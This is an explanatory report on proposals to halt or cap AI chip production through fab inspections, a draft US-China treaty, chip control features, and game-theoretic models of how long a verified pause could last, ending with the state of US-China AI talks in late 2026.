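*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists five measures for chip manufacturing and rates how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers argue for halting the development of superintelligence.

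| Measure | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new fabs | looking for signs that someone is building an advanced fab | High |
| Restrict inputs | controlling sales of EUV machines, wafers and other supplies | Medium |
| Inspect working fabs | checking that a fab keeps to an output cap or makes only approved designs | Medium |
| Verify a shutdown | confirming from satellite images and electricity use that a fab has stopped | High |
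| Require control features | checking that new chips contain mechanisms that govern their use | Low |

Satellite images can show that a fab has stopped, but not what a working fab makes, so inspectors have to go inside to enforce a cap or a list of approved designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras, inventory audits, employee interviews, and records of every transfer of chips and components along the supply chain.

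Even inside a fab, inspectors could have trouble telling which chip designs break the rules. American officials have acknowledged that foundries may struggle to work out a chip's speed from its design file. AI accelerators are easier to recognise once they have their high-bandwidth memory, which is added at the packaging plant, so inspectors would need access to packaging plants as well as fabs.

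*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Only two would limit chip production, while six would track it and three would have fabs inspected.

### A draft treaty and a moratorium

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some leading open models in 2025. A joint technical body would track every new AI chip from the logic and memory fabs, through packaging, to a declared data centre. If the body couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips.

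The coalition could also cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. The cap is meant to stop a country from building up capacity and then leaving the agreement. Members could sell each other chips fairly freely, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the coalition's whole executive council. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for machines because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for much longer.

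Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. They argue that dangerous AI may need more hardware than the world has built so far. AI chips come from a few dozen advanced fabs, and rival governments could confirm for themselves that those fabs had stopped making them. They suggest a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly even without limits on existing chips or research.

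That premise was easier to defend in mid-2025 than it is now. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a moratorium would come too late to prevent it.

Verifying a moratorium from outside the fabs would also be harder than Barnett and colleagues imply, because the fabs that make AI chips also make processors for phones and PCs. A satellite can confirm a moratorium only if the whole fab closes, so a moratorium on AI chips alone would need inspectors. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, so closing every leading-edge fab then would mostly have hurt other buyers.

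### What construction time contributes

A leading-edge fab takes years and thousands of workers to build. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one in secret today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years.

A secret fab would be discovered through its EUV machines even if nobody noticed the building. By Patel's figures, a fab that makes 20,000 3 nm wafers a month needs about eight EUV machines, which only ASML can supply and install.

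Existing fabs are harder to monitor than new ones. TSMC converts 5 nm lines to 3 nm without constructing a new building, and Chinese fabs could move some of their older lithography machines from car chips to 7 nm AI chips. Neither change would show up in a satellite image, so an agreement would depend more on inspecting working fabs than on searching for new ones.

Construction time also determines how much warning other countries would get if a member left the agreement. A country that had to build a fab would need two to three years to reach volume production and about another year to install the chips and train a model on them. A country with an intact but idle fab could have new chips in a data centre about six months after restarting the lines. Dismantling fabs would give much more warning than closing them, but it would make the agreement very expensive to reverse. China might still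 insist on dismantling, because nearly all the intact leading-edge fabs would be in Taiwan and subject to American export law.

### Control features and the chips already installed

A cap on output slows the growth of installed compute but doesn't remove any existing compute. If chipmakers held their yearly output of computing power at the past year's level, installed compute would still grow about 2.8-fold in three years, instead of almost 18-fold at the current rate. If they stopped production completely, installed compute would stay at its current level until chips wore out.

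Some proposals therefore try to control how chips are used. Engineers could design chips that report their location, need a renewable licence to run, or let an authority switch them off remotely. Most such features would go only into new chips, so their coverage depends on how fast new chips are added to old ones. If installed compute doubles every *D* months and owners retire nothing, the share made after the rule takes effect is, *t* months later,

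1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*)

With an assumed doubling time of ten months, new chips make up 56% of the total after a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth a year implies a doubling time of just under nine months, which raises the share to 62%.

| Chip production after the rule takes effect | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute doubles every ten months (assumption) | 56% | 81% | 92% |
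| Installed compute grows 2.6-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| Yearly output stays at the past year's level | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| 2.6-fold growth for one year, then no production | 62% | 62% | 62% |

A halt in production therefore limits the spread of control features, which are built into new chips. If chipmakers stop a year after the rule takes effect, 38% of compute lacks the features, and if they stop on the day it takes effect, all of it does. Inspectors would have to monitor the older chips, or engineers would have to retrofit them.

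Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions of these features that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat undetected. Weaker versions might take months. If serious work began in December 2026, secure chips would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. At Epoch AI's growth rate, they would make up 85% of installed compute two years later, between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. That is too late for forecasts of decisive AI in 2027 or 2028, but it could be in time for Metaculus's date of October 2032. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take only one to two years once the features exist, provided authorities already know where the chips are.

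### How long a pause could last

Growing compute can also undermine an agreement that everyone is obeying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for three years. It examines how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed, and whether both would still pay for enough inspection to prevent that.

One country starts six months ahead. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap between them each month. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

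If both countries stop and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Chipmakers keep adding compute during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later has more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years, although the gap in capability stays the same.

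The next step is to find how much inspection would deter cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country then gains nothing by cheating as long as

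*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*

A shorter response time therefore requires more intensive inspection. Inspection also reduces the value of the pause to each country by 27 × *m*, in the same units. Before that reduction, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each will accept *m* only up to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the burden of enough inspection to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the pause, so the countries would no longer agree to pause.

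This date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of inspection moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves to month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original inspection cost. If both countries committed to doing the same amount of safety research, the pause would be more valuable and would extend to month 25.5.

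Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. His conclusion that growing compute shortens the response time depends less on those values. But that conclusion matters only if a temporary lead is decisive. In his example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after three years and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts.

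Gan's equations can be used to make a rough estimate of the effect of a cap on chip production, though he doesn't model one. At Epoch AI's growth rate, with the follower's starting position recalculated to match, the agreement lasts until about month 26. If yearly chip output were capped at the past year's level, installed compute would grow 2.8-fold over the three-year pause. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a secret programme would be only about 1.7 times as fast at the end as at the start. It would have to be at least 2.5 times as fast to bring catch-up time below 6.89 months, so the agreement could last the whole three years. With no new chips, catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

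Capping production at today's output would thus give a pause much of the benefit of halting production entirely, and chips with control features would slowly replace older ones. The model leaves out some drawbacks of a cap, including the need for fab inspections and the lost value of the chips that would not be made.

### Better algorithms under a cap

Developers could keep improving AI without new chips by finding better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Barnett tested how much limits on compute would have prevented this in the past. He catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated from the original papers how much computing went into each.

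Many algorithmic innovations needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, used one machine with eight processors. A limit of eight Nvidia H100s, or of the total computing used to train GPT-2, would have excluded only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

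A cap on chip production would be far looser than the limits he tested, because developers would keep every chip they already have. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, two years of better algorithms would help a developer as much as having nine times as many chips.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress than that. The study covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing on large models. The compute used for a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If hardware needs keep rising too, the median innovation in 2028 will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. In Whitfill's model, algorithms improve more and more slowly once the compute for experiments stops growing.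 However, researchers who were short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and look for ideas that take less compute to test.

A cap on production would therefore slow algorithmic progress by an uncertain amount, but wouldn't stop it. For this reason, the draft treaty also bans some AI research. The ban would be much harder to verify than a fab shutdown, because inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers were working on.

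### Chips in hiding

A country could also break the agreement with chips it already has. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could name the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but would still miss on the order of a million chips.

Small data centres are easy to hide. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A single study estimates that satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

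Sites below that size could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to do so. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. To prevent this, the draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to move into a declared site within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

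If inspectors track every new chip from the fab to its destination, hidden stocks can't grow, and authorities would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. A halt in production has a drawback here too, since hidden chips wouldn't become obsolete if nobody were making better ones.

### States that refuse to join

The draft treaty would deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries that don't join, though they could still rent monitored computing power from members. The threat of losing access would be strong against most countries, because none of them could equip a leading-edge fab without ASML and the other toolmakers.

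China is the main exception. If Nvidia's supply stopped and Huawei's didn't, China would soon be adding more AI chips than the United States. Barnett and colleagues suggest that one country could impose a moratorium alone as a last resort. If the United States did so, it would give up most of its advantage in new chips.

Taiwan would have to take part as well, although most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the inspection of its nuclear plants as a precedent. Taiwan hasn't joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fab inspections and a cap on production would be harder for Taiwan to accept. The inspections would expose TSMC's trade secrets to a body that China helps to lead, and the cap would shrink the industry that many Taiwanese believe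 protects them from China.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would also have to agree, and the Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act suggests they might strongly resist a rule that cuts their companies' sales.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but, as far as their published statements show, not about limiting chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American announcement calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement has almost the same wording but uses the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

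The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went there hoping to share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the channel for serious incidents. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

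American export rules require foundries to file quarterly reports, which are the closest thing to an official count of AI chips at the fab. The reports cover only some customers and aren't available to China, and the rules don't limit output.

Governments and chip companies have meanwhile committed themselves to making more chips, through subsidies, trade deals and new plants.
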